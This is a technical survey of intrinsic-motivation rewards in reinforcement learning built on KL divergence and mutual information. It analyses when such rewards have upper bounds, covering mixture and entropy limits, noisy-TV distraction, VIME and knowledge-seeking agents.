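# Unbounded KL-divergence and mutual-information objectives in intrinsic motivation

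## Intrinsic rewards, KL divergence and mutual information

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. Its environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward r. The agent's policy π is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Learning consists of adjusting the policy to raise the expected discounted return,

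J(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

Reward usually comes from the task, as points in a game or a bonus for reaching a goal. This extrinsic reward works well when it arrives often and badly when it is sparse. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the standard example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent scores only by finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. An agent that tries actions at random almost never does either, so it has nothing to learn from. Xu, McCane and colleagues (2020), in *MIME*, give a rough measure of the problem using an empty two-dimensional plane with a single rewarded spot. In single runs, an agent with only the task reward took 2,059,459 steps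 to find the spot, while an agent that also earned reward wherever its predictions of the next state were wrong took 22,919, about one-ninetieth as many.

The extra payment in that experiment is an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes from its own experience or its own model of the environment. The usual practice is to add it to the task reward with a weight η:

r = r_ext + η·r_int.

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers typically fix this weight and tune it by hand, and that its value strongly affects learning. Designers who fix the weight are assuming that r_int stays at roughly the same scale. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at the end of a 500-step episode, and the weighted intrinsic reward averages 0.001 per step, or 0.5 per episode. If the intrinsic reward grows tenfold during training, it adds up to 5 per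 episode, and the task reward becomes a small part of the total.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards come from information theory, and three quantities cover nearly all of them. The entropy of a random variable X is its average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325 nats, because its outcome is easier to guess. With n possible outcomes, the entropy is at most ln n. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

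The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Let P be the fair coin and let Q be a forecast that gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1. Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.368, so the order matters. Now keep the coin fair and make the forecast more and more lopsided:

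| Probability that Q gives to tails | KL(P‖Q) in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 |
| 0.000001 | 6.21 |
| 0 | infinite |

The coin is the same in every row. Once Q's probability for tails is small, each further thousandfold cut adds about 3.45 nats to the KL divergence, so the divergence has no upper bound.

Mutual information measures how much two variables tell about each other. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

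I(X;Y) = KL(P(X,Y)‖P(X)P(Y)) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Take an agent that presses a left or a right button with equal probability, and a light that comes on at the matching side nine times in ten. Before the press, the uncertainty about the light is 0.693 nats. Afterwards it is 0.325. The mutual information between button and light is the difference, 0.368 nats.

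### From the average to the payment

Mutual information is a property of a whole distribution. At any one time step the agent has a single action and a single outcome in hand, and many methods pay it the log ratio for that one pair,

log [p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y))],

whose average over all pairs is the mutual information. With the buttons and the light, the agent receives ln 1.8 = 0.588 when the light matches and ln 0.2 = −1.609 when it does not. Nine parts of the one and one part of the other average to 0.368. As Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out, a single value can be negative even though the average cannot.

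The reward on a single step can also be far larger than the average. Suppose the agent presses the right button only once in a thousand times, and the light always matches. The mutual information is then only 0.008 nats, because there is little uncertainty to remove. But when the agent does press right, the log ratio is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. An upper bound on the average therefore doesn't limit the individual rewards that the learning algorithm has to handle.

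There is a further gap between theory and practice. The agent seldom knows the true probabilities, so a neural network q estimates them. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), which uses a mutual-information reward to produce varied robot movements for pretraining, derives the consequence for a hidden label Z and an observation Y:

I(Z;Y) = E[log q(z|y) − log p(z)] + E[KL(p(z|y)‖q(z|y))].

Because the last term cannot be negative, the average reward computed with q is at most the true mutual information, and equals it only when q is exact. This bound holds for the average under the true distribution but does not limit individual rewards.

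### Where these quantities serve as rewards

KL divergence can be used to reward information gain. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible models of its environment, and its intrinsic reward is the KL divergence from its belief before an observation to its belief after it. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) adds this divergence to the task reward after each step. Its average over possible next states is the mutual information between the next state and the unknown parameters of the model. Each intrinsic reward is a full KL divergence, so it is never negative.

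Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures an agent's control over what it senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the largest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and its later sensor readings. In a discrete, deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach, so an agent that can step to any of four neighbouring squares has an empowerment of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

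Skill discovery methods give the policy a random label z, fixed for the whole episode, and reward it for visiting states from which the label can be inferred. In the best-known version, *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta et al., 2018), the reward at each state is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is a network trained to predict the label. Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward.

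### Two separate faults

KL divergence has no general upper bound, so a reward built on it might keep rising while the agent explores no better than before. In Xu and colleagues' method, a world model learns to increase the mutual information between its input and its output, while the agent seeks out whatever the model represents badly. They named the lack of a bound as a limitation, writing that maximising mutual information means maximising a KL divergence that is "theoretically without upper bound". They then described a different problem, which is that if the model merely learns to copy its input, the agent gets about the same reward for every observation, familiar or new.

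An intrinsic reward can grow without limit, and it can encourage the wrong behavior. Either problem can occur without the other, and much confusion about intrinsic rewards comes from treating them as one.

An intrinsic reward based on mutual information can grow without limit. Belikov gives an example in which the next state equals the agent's action plus a little random noise, both Gaussian. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the mutual information between action and next state goes to infinity, so a more precise sensor would raise the reward even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same. The agent can also raise the reward by widening the range of its actions. Once the noise is small compared with that range, each doubling of the range adds about 0.69 nats. This growth becomes a problem when the intrinsic reward is added to the extrinsic reward, as in r_ext + η·r_int. If no single reward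 exceeds R, the discounted return cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), which is 100R for γ = 0.99. A designer can use this limit to choose η, but an unbounded reward has no such limit.

An intrinsic reward can be bounded and still reward the wrong thing. In the classic example, which involves no KL divergence, an agent rewarded for prediction error meets a television showing static. The static is unpredictable, so the agent keeps earning reward even though there is nothing to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes this as confusing uncertainty that more data would reduce with uncertainty that no amount of data can reduce. Xu and colleagues put such a screen in one room of a maze in the game *Doom*. Their prediction-error agent got stuck in front of it, even though the fixed range of pixel values puts a practical limit on the error at any one step.

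Skill discovery can also go wrong when the mutual-information objective is modest in size. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that two skills can be distinguishable even if the states they visit differ only slightly. They therefore train each skill to act as randomly as possible while remaining distinguishable.

The clearest evidence that these faults can occur separately comes from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026), which describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently sets its mode. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on and answers button presses with digits and colours according to probabilities the agent already knows. The alarm is audible in both modes. Inspecting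 is the better exploration in the sense that an inspecting agent's record is enough to simulate everything a playing agent would have seen, but not the reverse. The paper derives which policies maximise each of several rewards.

| Reward | Upper limit on one payment | What the maximising policies do |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for rarely seen observations | 1 | Play (scoring horizons of 64 steps or more) |
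| Surprise: −log of the forecast probability | no limit | Play |
| Squared version: minus the forecast probability | 0 | Play |
| Empowerment | 1 bit in this machine | Play |
| Information gain about the alarm | no limit | Inspect |

The rows for surprise and information gain, for empowerment, and for the squared version of surprise all hold at every discount factor below 1. Surprise uses a logarithm that can grow without limit as the forecast probability approaches zero, whereas the squared version always lies between −1 and 0. Replacing surprise with the squared version removes the scale problem completely, but the agent still plays with the display.

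In an example from Viteri and colleagues, by contrast, information gain is unbounded but still selects the right policy. They assign half the prior probability to an alarm never ringing and spread the other half over the possible ringing times, with each tick half as likely as the one before. If an agent that plays hears the alarm right after twenty silent ticks, it receives a reward of about 21 bits at that tick, and a later alarm would give an even larger reward. But such late alarms are so improbable that the expected total reward over an unlimited run is only two bits.

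These exact calculations for a small invented machine show which behaviour a reward favours, not what a trained network will end up doing. Marking empowerment down for poor exploration is also a little unfair, since Salge and colleagues say it was not designed to explore. Information gain is not safe in every form either. Belikov gives the example of an agent throwing a fair die. If the agent's belief concerns the current state of the world, each throw gives it ln 6 = 1.79 nats of information, and it can keep throwing the die for ever. If the belief instead concerned the die's fixed odds, the reward would fade as the agent learned them. The average reward from the die never exceeds 1.79 nats, so a cap above that would not change the agent's behaviour. Reducing η would not help either if the agent receives only intrinsic reward, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not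 change which policy maximises it.

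## How to tell whether a KL or mutual-information objective has an upper bound

Before training, a designer can check whether a proposed reward has an upper bound by writing it as KL(P‖Q), stating what P and Q are, and asking whether Q can give an event an arbitrarily small fraction of the probability P gives it. If that fraction never falls below some fixed positive value, the reward has an upper bound determined by that value. Otherwise, the reward may still be bounded for another reason, which the designer has to find. The bound must hold for every policy the agent could learn, because an agent that maximises the reward will seek out situations that make it large.

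### Two ways for KL divergence to grow without limit

KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever some event has positive probability under P and zero probability under Q, however rare the event is under P. Bian and Bollt (2025) include this rule in their definition of the divergence in *The problem of infinite information flow*. The divergence grows slowly as the event's probability under Q approaches zero. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) shows that if an outcome has probability 1 under P and ν under Q, the divergence is −ln ν. When ν is 10⁻³⁸, near the bottom of the range that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can handle, the divergence is only about 87 nats. Somewhat below that, the computer rounds ν to zero and the reward becomes infinite.

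Greater precision has the same effect without any zeros, and the growth is much faster. Let P and Q be bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same spread σ, P centred on 1 and Q centred on 0. At a point x the log ratio is

log [p(x)/q(x)] = [x² − (x − 1)²]/(2σ²) = (2x − 1)/(2σ²).

The average of x under P is 1, so KL(P‖Q) = 1/(2σ²). That is 0.5 nats for σ = 1, 50 nats for σ = 0.1 and 5,000 nats for σ = 0.01.

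The centres stay one unit apart throughout. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) warn in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that KL divergence can be large even when the data samples differ very little. This can happen with the bell curves because the formula measures the gap between their centres in units of the spread. A divergence of 5,000 nats means that the centres are 100 spreads apart, whether the unit is a metre or a micrometre. Normalising the observations doesn't help, because it rescales the gap and the spread by the same factor.

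A KL reward that compares two Gaussian predictions can grow without limit if a network learns their standard deviation. As the standard deviation shrinks, the same difference between the means produces a larger divergence. Fixing the standard deviation and limiting the range of the means gives the reward an upper bound. With σ = 0.1 and both means between −1 and 1, the divergence is at most 2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 200 nats per coordinate. Divergences of independent coordinates add up, so a prediction with 32 coordinates could reach 6,400 nats.

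### The mixture bound

A simple condition rules out both kinds of growth. Suppose Q gives every event at least a share w of the probability that P gives it, with w greater than zero. Then P(x)/Q(x) is at most 1/w at every outcome, and its logarithm is at most log(1/w). KL divergence is the average of that logarithm, and an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. Hence

KL(P‖Q) ≤ log(1/w).

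This is the mixture bound. Q meets the condition exactly when it is a mixture that draws from P with probability w and from another distribution R the rest of the time. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (Melbourne, Talukdar and colleagues, 2018) proves the bound for both continuous and discrete distributions. It also proves a sharper version, which multiplies log(1/w) by the total variation distance between P and R. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and R give to any one event, so it never exceeds 1.

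For the bell curves, if P is compared with an equal mixture of P and Q (w = 1/2), the sharper version of the bound limits the divergence to 0.27, 0.69 and 0.69 nats for σ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The corresponding values of KL(P‖Q) were 0.5, 50 and 5,000 nats.

Several common rewards meet the condition by construction. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) write the mutual information between skill and state as the average KL divergence from each skill's state distribution to the average distribution across skills. With K equally likely skills, each skill's distribution makes up 1/K of that average distribution, so its divergence cannot exceed log K, or 3.91 nats for 50 skills. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their equal average, so the share is 1/2 and the limit is log 2. In a belief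 update, Q is the agent's belief before the observation. An agent that becomes certain of a hypothesis it had given probability w receives a reward of exactly log(1/w), and if w is the smallest probability in its prior belief, no observation can give a larger reward.

That w must come from the belief just before the observation, which may differ greatly from the belief at the start of training. For example, a late alarm in Viteri and colleagues' machine could yield 21 bits because its probability had fallen to about one in two million after twenty silent ticks.

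The mixture bound also implies that large information gains can come only from observations the agent thought unlikely. An exact Bayesian agent's current belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after its next observation, weighted by the probability of each observation. This average gives each later belief a weight of at least the probability of the observation that leads to it. So if the agent gave an observation probability w, the information gain from it is at most log(1/w), even with infinitely many hypotheses.

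Designers sometimes compare two mixtures of the same components, such as two blends of the same old and new experience. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2019) proves that the KL divergence between such mixtures is also bounded. If the mixture used as Q has weights β and 1 − β, the bound is log(1/[β(1 − β)]), whatever the weights in the other mixture. For β = 0.1, the bound is 2.41 nats.

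No such limit exists when the reference Q need not contain P. Examples of such references include a fixed target distribution over states, an earlier version of the policy, a second network's forecast, and a network trained to imitate a mixture. The true average of 50 skills always contains each skill with a share of 1/50, which gives a limit of log 50. That limit no longer applies if the average is replaced by a network fitted to it, because the network may give almost no probability to states that one skill has only just begun to visit.

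A divergence can fail the test and still be finite. For the two bell curves with σ = 1, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) grows without limit as x increases, so no w works, but the divergence is only half a nat. Failure means that the form of the reward does not impose an upper bound, so any bound has to come from the environment or from restrictions on the networks.

### The entropy limit on mutual information

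Mutual information is a KL divergence, but P and Q are not free to drift apart, because both come from the same two variables and a change in P changes Q as well. For discrete variables this keeps the divergence finite whenever either entropy is finite. In the formula

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

the remaining uncertainty H(Y|X) cannot be negative, so the mutual information is at most H(Y). Swapping X and Y shows that it is also at most H(X). The limit is therefore the smaller of the two entropies. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, a 2018 paper on estimating mutual information from samples, states the same fact: two variables cannot share more information than one of them contains.

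The mutual information between a variable and an exact copy of itself equals the variable's entropy, I(X;X) = H(X), so it is infinite only when the entropy is. For a fair coin, it is 0.693 nats. The common claim that mutual information is always unbounded is therefore wrong. Ozair and colleagues write that it "is infinite when the random variables are identical", and Xu and colleagues argue that a mutual-information objective has no upper bound because KL divergence has none. Both claims need correcting for variables with finite entropy. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) states that when one variable is an exact, reversible function of the other, their mutual information is infinite if they are continuous and equal to the Shannon entropy if they are discrete.

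Only one of the variables has to be discrete. Melbourne and colleagues show that the formula H(X) − H(X|Z) still holds when X is discrete and Z is continuous. If an agent has four possible actions, the mutual information between its action and its next camera image is therefore at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, whatever the camera's resolution. The mixture bound gives the same limit. The overall distribution of images is a mixture in which the images that follow action x have weight p(x), so the KL divergence from each action's image distribution to the overall distribution is at most log[1/p(x)]. The average of log[1/p(x)] over the actions is their entropy.

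A finite limit can still be too high to be useful. A grey image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels has an entropy of up to about 39,000 nats, so the entropy limit on the mutual information between two such images is of very little use to a designer. The objection that computers store everything in finitely many bits has the same problem. A 32-bit number can hold up to 22 nats, so every reward computed from such numbers has a finite entropy limit, but with a few hundred of them the limit is thousands of nats.

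A discrete variable can also have infinite entropy, if it has infinitely many possible values and their probabilities fall off slowly enough. Bian and Bollt therefore find that mutual information can be finite or infinite in the discrete case. The alarm machine's prior covers infinitely many ringing times but has an entropy of only two bits, which is why the expected total information gain is limited to two bits.

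### When one continuous variable determines another

Mutual information is infinite between continuous variables when one determines the other without noise. Suppose an agent's next position is an exact function of its action, and both are continuous. Every pair of action and position then lies on a single curve, so the joint distribution P gives that curve probability 1. Under the distribution Q, which draws the action and position independently, the probability of landing exactly on the curve is zero. The mutual information, which is the KL divergence of P from Q, is therefore infinite.

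Bian and Bollt prove this for any function whose output ranges over a continuum. But if a continuous temperature determines whether a switch is on or off, the mutual information is at most ln 2, because the switch has only two states.

H(Y) is not an upper bound on mutual information when Y is continuous, because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. A Gaussian has an entropy of 1.42 nats when σ = 1, −0.88 when σ = 0.1 and −3.19 when σ = 0.01, and its entropy goes to minus infinity as σ approaches zero. H(Y|X) can therefore be negative too, so the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), can exceed H(Y) by any amount.

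*Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) gives another proof that the mutual information is infinite, by dividing the range of the determined variable into bins. X determines the bin, so the mutual information between them equals the bin's entropy. For a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 4.6 nats with 100 bins and 6.9 nats with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of bins adds 2.3 nats, without limit. *Predictability in the large* makes the same point about measurement. A real number carries infinite information to an observer with perfect accuracy, but a finite amount to any other observer.

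Simulated robots with continuous actions and no sensor noise can easily meet these conditions, and the program's output may not show it. Bian and Bollt point out that estimates from finite data are finite even when the true value is infinite, so a modest estimate during training is not evidence that the objective has an upper bound.

Adding noise makes the true value finite, but the value may then depend only on the noise. Bian and Bollt show this with a family of simple systems, each of which multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number d and keeps the part after the decimal point. The larger d is, the less an approximate reading of the input helps to predict the output. Yet with uniformly distributed noise of size ε, the mutual information is ln(1/ε) for every d. An agent rewarded with this quantity would therefore receive the same reward when d is 100 as when d is 2.

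Sorting input and output into bins works better in this example. With an evenly distributed input and 300 bins, the mutual information is 5.0 nats for d = 2 and 1.1 nats for d = 100. The designer still chooses the bin width, and finer bins raise both values, so the difference between two systems is more informative than either value alone.

Adding noise does not bound the objective if the agent can take arbitrarily large actions. Belikov therefore recommends restricting the range or standard deviation of the actions as well as adding noise to actions or observations. In his example of an action plus Gaussian noise, an action standard deviation of at most 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 limit the mutual information to at most ½ ln(1 + 100) ≈ 2.31 nats.

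The same problem arises with beliefs about the environment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that a continuous set of possible environments typically has infinite entropy, so the entropy gives no finite limit on the total information an agent could gain. The paper avoids this by having the agent learn a chosen target that requires only a finite number of bits, instead of the whole environment. For example, an agent that needs to know a coin's bias only to the nearest hundredth has about 100 possibilities to distinguish, so ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats are enough.

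### Direction, single payments and totals

Swapping the arguments of KL(P‖Q) can turn a bounded reward into an unbounded one. Let U be the uniform distribution over n outcomes. Then KL(P‖U) = ln n − H(P), which never exceeds ln n, whereas KL(U‖P) goes to infinity as the probability P assigns to any outcome approaches zero. Self-certainty, a reward for language models, uses KL(U‖P), with P as the model's distribution, so it has no upper bound. The order also matters for belief updates. If an agent holds two equally likely hypotheses and an observation rules one out, KL(new‖old) is ln 2, but KL(old‖new) is infinite.

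Even when the KL divergence is unbounded in both directions, it may grow much faster in one. For example, for two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the divergence is 4.1 nats if P is the narrow distribution and 4,995 nats if P is the wide one. The second value is so large because most of the wide distribution's probability lies where the narrow one has almost none.

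A limit on the average reward may not limit the reward at a single step. The mixture bound limits every individual log ratio from above, but the entropy bound limits only the average, so a button pressed once in a thousand times could give a reward of 6.9 nats when the mutual information was 0.008 nats. Neither result limits the log ratio from below. With 50 equally likely labels, the skill reward log q(z|y) − log p(z) in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* is at most 3.91 nats, since q cannot exceed 1. But if the network gives the true label a probability of one in a million, the reward is −9.9 nats, and a smaller probability would lower it further. With a continuous label, q is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the reward has no upper limit either.

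Some estimators have a formula that limits how large each reward can be. The estimator in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) scores the true sample alongside K − 1 random alternatives, then takes the logarithm of K times the true sample's share of the total score. That share cannot exceed 1, so the reward cannot exceed log K, even if the mutual information being estimated is infinite.

A bounded divergence can also lose its bound when a program computes it from samples. *DyJR* (2026), a method for training language models on mathematics and code, penalises a model for drifting away from its own recent successful answers. The penalty approximates a Jensen–Shannon divergence, and for each stored token it computes

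f(u) = u·ln u − (u + 1)·ln[(u + 1)/2],

where u is the token's present probability divided by its probability when the model produced it. With exact sampling, the average of f is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence and so at most 1.39 nats. A token that has become a thousand times more likely nevertheless contributes 686. The paper states plainly that the bound on the divergence does not carry over to individual terms or to their gradients. Computing the same divergence by drawing samples from P and taking the log of P over the average would cap each term at ln 2, but those terms could be negative without limit. The designer therefore has to check the formula in the code as well as the divergence it stands for.

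Finally, if the reward is at most B per step, the discounted return is at most B/(1 − γ). For 50 skills, this bound is 391 nats with γ = 0.99 and 3,912 nats with γ = 0.999. Without discounting, the return has no upper bound unless the episode ends. If B bounds only the average reward in each state, the same formula bounds the expected return, but a single run can exceed it.

A bounded reward can still outweigh the task reward. With γ = 0.99, the total intrinsic reward for 50 skills stays below an immediate task reward of 1 only if its weight η is below 0.0026. If the task reward is 500 steps away, discounting reduces its present value to less than 0.007, and η must be about 150 times smaller.

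| Check | What gives an upper limit | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does Q contain P? | A guaranteed share w: log(1/w) | Q is fixed, out of date or a separately trained network |
| Can the spread shrink? | A fixed spread and a limited range for the centres | A network learns the spread, with no minimum |
| Is either variable discrete? | The smaller entropy | Both are continuous and one determines the other |
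| Which way does the KL run? | From P to uniform over n outcomes: log n | From uniform to P |
| What can one step pay? | A cap on each log ratio | The limit covers only the average, or there is no floor |
| What can a whole run pay? | B/(1 − γ) for a step limit B | No discounting and no end to the episode |

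## Information-gain rewards: how large they get and how they shrink

A single information-gain reward can be very large, but the average reward normally falls as the agent learns. The total may or may not be bounded, depending on the agent's prior. In practice, whether the reward fades also depends on how the designer modifies it after it is computed.

### Expected information gain is a mutual information

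Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, p(θ) for the agent's current belief about them, and s′ for the next state after some action. The average information gain, over the next states that the agent expects, is

Σ p(s′) Σ p(θ|s′) ln [p(θ|s′)/p(θ)].

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(s′) turns p(s′)·p(θ|s′) into the joint probability p(s′,θ), which gives

Σ p(s′,θ) ln [p(s′,θ)/(p(s′)·p(θ))] = I(S′;θ).

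Expected information gain is the mutual information between the next state and the unknown facts. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) derive this identity in *Planning to Be Surprised* and use it to plan exploration several steps ahead.

The mutual information also equals H(S′) − H(S′|θ), which explains why information gain can stop rewarding an agent for watching the television showing static. H(S′) is the agent's total uncertainty about the next picture, and H(S′|θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew exactly how the television worked. The agent earns some reward while it is still learning that the static is random. Once it knows this, the two entropies are equal and the expected reward is zero.

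The identity holds when the average is over the agent's own forecast p(s′). Houthooft and colleagues write the same formula but average over the environment's true behaviour, which can give a much higher value if the agent's forecast is badly wrong.

### How the prior limits the total

Suppose the agent considers a finite or countable list of possible worlds. The expected gains from successive observations add up, so the expected total after n steps is the mutual information between the true world and all n observations. By the entropy limit, this total cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, the agent's initial belief. With eight equally likely worlds, the limit is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, or 3 bits, no matter how many observations the agent makes. If each observation rules out half of the remaining worlds, the agent gains 1 bit from each of the first three observations and nothing from later ones.

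The limit can be large. If a building's walls show a million fixed random digits, they add a million times ln 10, or about 2.3 million nats, to the entropy of the prior, and an agent could spend a very long time reading them. The reward is still bounded and the agent is learning, but what it learns may be of no use for the task.

The prior's entropy H limits the expected total reward, but a single run can exceed it. Suppose the agent gives one world a probability w of one in a million and another world the rest. The entropy of this prior is only 0.000015 nats. If the unlikely world is the real one, the observation that proves it gives a reward of log(1/w), or 13.8 nats, almost a million times the expected total. H still limits the average reward in the unlikely world, because that world contributes w times its own expected total to an overall average that cannot exceed H. Its expected total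 is therefore at most H/w, or 14.8 nats in this example. Bounded measures of belief change, such as the Hellinger distance, prevent such large rewards.

Sun and colleagues stress that information gains are additive only in expectation. Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses, and one observation moves its belief in the first from 0.5 to 0.9 before the next moves it back to 0.5. The agent receives 0.368 nats and then 0.511 nats, a total of 0.879, even though its belief is back where it started and there were only 0.693 nats to learn. An exact Bayesian agent expects such reversals to be rare enough that its average total stays within 0.693 nats. There is no such guarantee for a network that forgets and relearns, which would receive the reward each time.

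### Knowledge-seeking agents and infinite entropy

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, made information gain an agent's only goal. The agent chooses actions to learn as much as possible about which environment in a countable class it is in. They prove that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It does not count noise as information, and it avoids traps it could not escape. They are most interested in the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute, with a prior that favours environments with short programs.

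Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write this prior as 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Its entropy is infinite because there are enough long programs to make the average of K infinite. Orseau and colleagues designed their agent for any countable class and any prior, so infinite entropy does not rule the agent out. But over an unlimited lifetime the expected total may then be infinite, and the agent cannot rank two policies whose expected totals are both infinite. To avoid this, the objective needs a limited or discounted future, or a different prior.

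Leike and Hutter give the agent a finite lifetime of m steps. If there are k possible observations at each step, the agent can gain at most m·ln k nats in expectation, which is the maximum entropy of the observations. That is 2,303 nats for 1,000 steps with ten possible observations. Discounting also bounds the total. With ten possible observations and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted total is at most ln 10/0.01, or 230 nats.

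Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, change the prior instead. They use 2^(−K(1+ε)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, and any ε above zero makes the entropy finite. Their agent also pursues a task reward, but it never adds information gain to that reward. It uses information gain to decide how often to explore. The agent plans "expeditions" of every length m, and the probability of taking the next action of a given expedition is

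min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}.

This probability is at most 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for a two-step one, however much there is to learn. Because the prior has finite entropy, the expected information gains shrink towards zero and the agent explores less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that its performance on the task approaches the best possible in every computable environment, provided the agent does not become ever more far-sighted.

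BayesExp, another agent in this family, follows its information-seeking policy only while the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero. In both designs, a huge information gain cannot swamp the task reward, because the two are never added together. No computer could run these agents exactly, because they consider every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues tested theirs in small grid worlds, where the class of possible environments was manageable.

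### Continuous parameters: no limit, but slow growth

Most practical models have continuous parameters, and the prior's entropy then gives no finite limit. The simplest case is an agent that learns the mean of a Gaussian. Suppose its prior for the mean has variance s² and each observation adds noise of the same variance. After n observations the variance of its belief is s²/(1 + n), whatever the observations were. The entropy of a Gaussian falls by half the logarithm of the factor by which its variance shrinks, so the expected total information gain is

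½·ln(1 + n).

| Observations n | Expected total in nats | Expected reward for the nth observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.00005 |

The nth observation yields an information-gain reward of about 1/(2n) nats on average. The total reward has no upper limit, but the second 2.3 nats take a hundred times as many observations as the first 2.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted total over an endless run is about 2 nats, compared with 35 if every observation yielded as much as the first.

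The reward can still be large if the sensor is very precise or if an observation is far from what the agent expected. If the noise has one-hundredth of the prior's standard deviation, the first observation alone gives an average reward of ½·ln(1 + 10,000) = 4.6 nats. In the original example, a first observation ten standard deviations from the prior mean moves the agent's estimate by five standard deviations and gives a reward of 12.6 nats. Such an observation almost never happens if the agent's model is right, but it may happen every day if the sensor sometimes fails.

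Sun and colleagues find the same slow growth when an agent learns the bias of a coin, starting from the belief that every bias is equally likely. The expected total gain rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of flips. They also bound the expected gain from the next observation when an agent learns the probabilities of S possible next states. The agent starts with the standard Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. If n is the number of imaginary and real observations together, the expected gain is less than (S − 1)/(2n), or 0.005 nats for a coin with n = 100. The bound holds for any sequence of observations, including one that the true environment could never produce.

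The reward fades only if the agent runs out of things to learn. Sun and colleagues construct an environment in which new gambling machines keep appearing, each with vastly more possible outcomes than the last. The first pull of a machine with n outcomes gives a reward of roughly ln n nats, and n grows so quickly that the discounted total is infinite for every positive discount factor. They conclude that the environment's "total information content", or its growth rate, must have a limit. Real environments rarely grow like that, but a milder version of the problem is common. For example, each new level of a game brings new things to learn and raises the reward again, which is usually what the designer wants.

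### VIME: information gain in a neural network

A neural network has too many parameters for exact belief updates, so VIME (Houthooft et al., 2016) approximates them. It predicts the next state with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. Together, these distributions represent the agent's belief about how the environment works. After each transition, VIME calculates how that transition would change the distributions and rewards the agent with the KL divergence from the old distributions to the new ones.

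For a single weight whose mean moves from μ to μ′ and whose standard deviation moves from σ to σ′, that divergence is

½·[(σ′/σ)² − 1 − ln(σ′/σ)² + (μ′ − μ)²/σ²].

As with the two bell curves, the last term measures the change in the mean in units of the old standard deviation. The same shift therefore produces a larger reward as the network's uncertainty falls, and the formula has no upper bound.

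This need not make the reward grow during training, because a more certain agent should also change its beliefs less. In the example of the Gaussian mean, the standard deviation after n observations is about s/√n but the typical shift is only about s/n, so the last term falls like 1/n. VIME's faster version has a similar safeguard because it moves each mean by λσ²g, where g is the slope of the training loss for that weight and λ is a step size of 0.01. Substituting this shift into the last term gives a reward of ½λ²σ²g² for each mean, which falls as σ falls if the slope stays the same.

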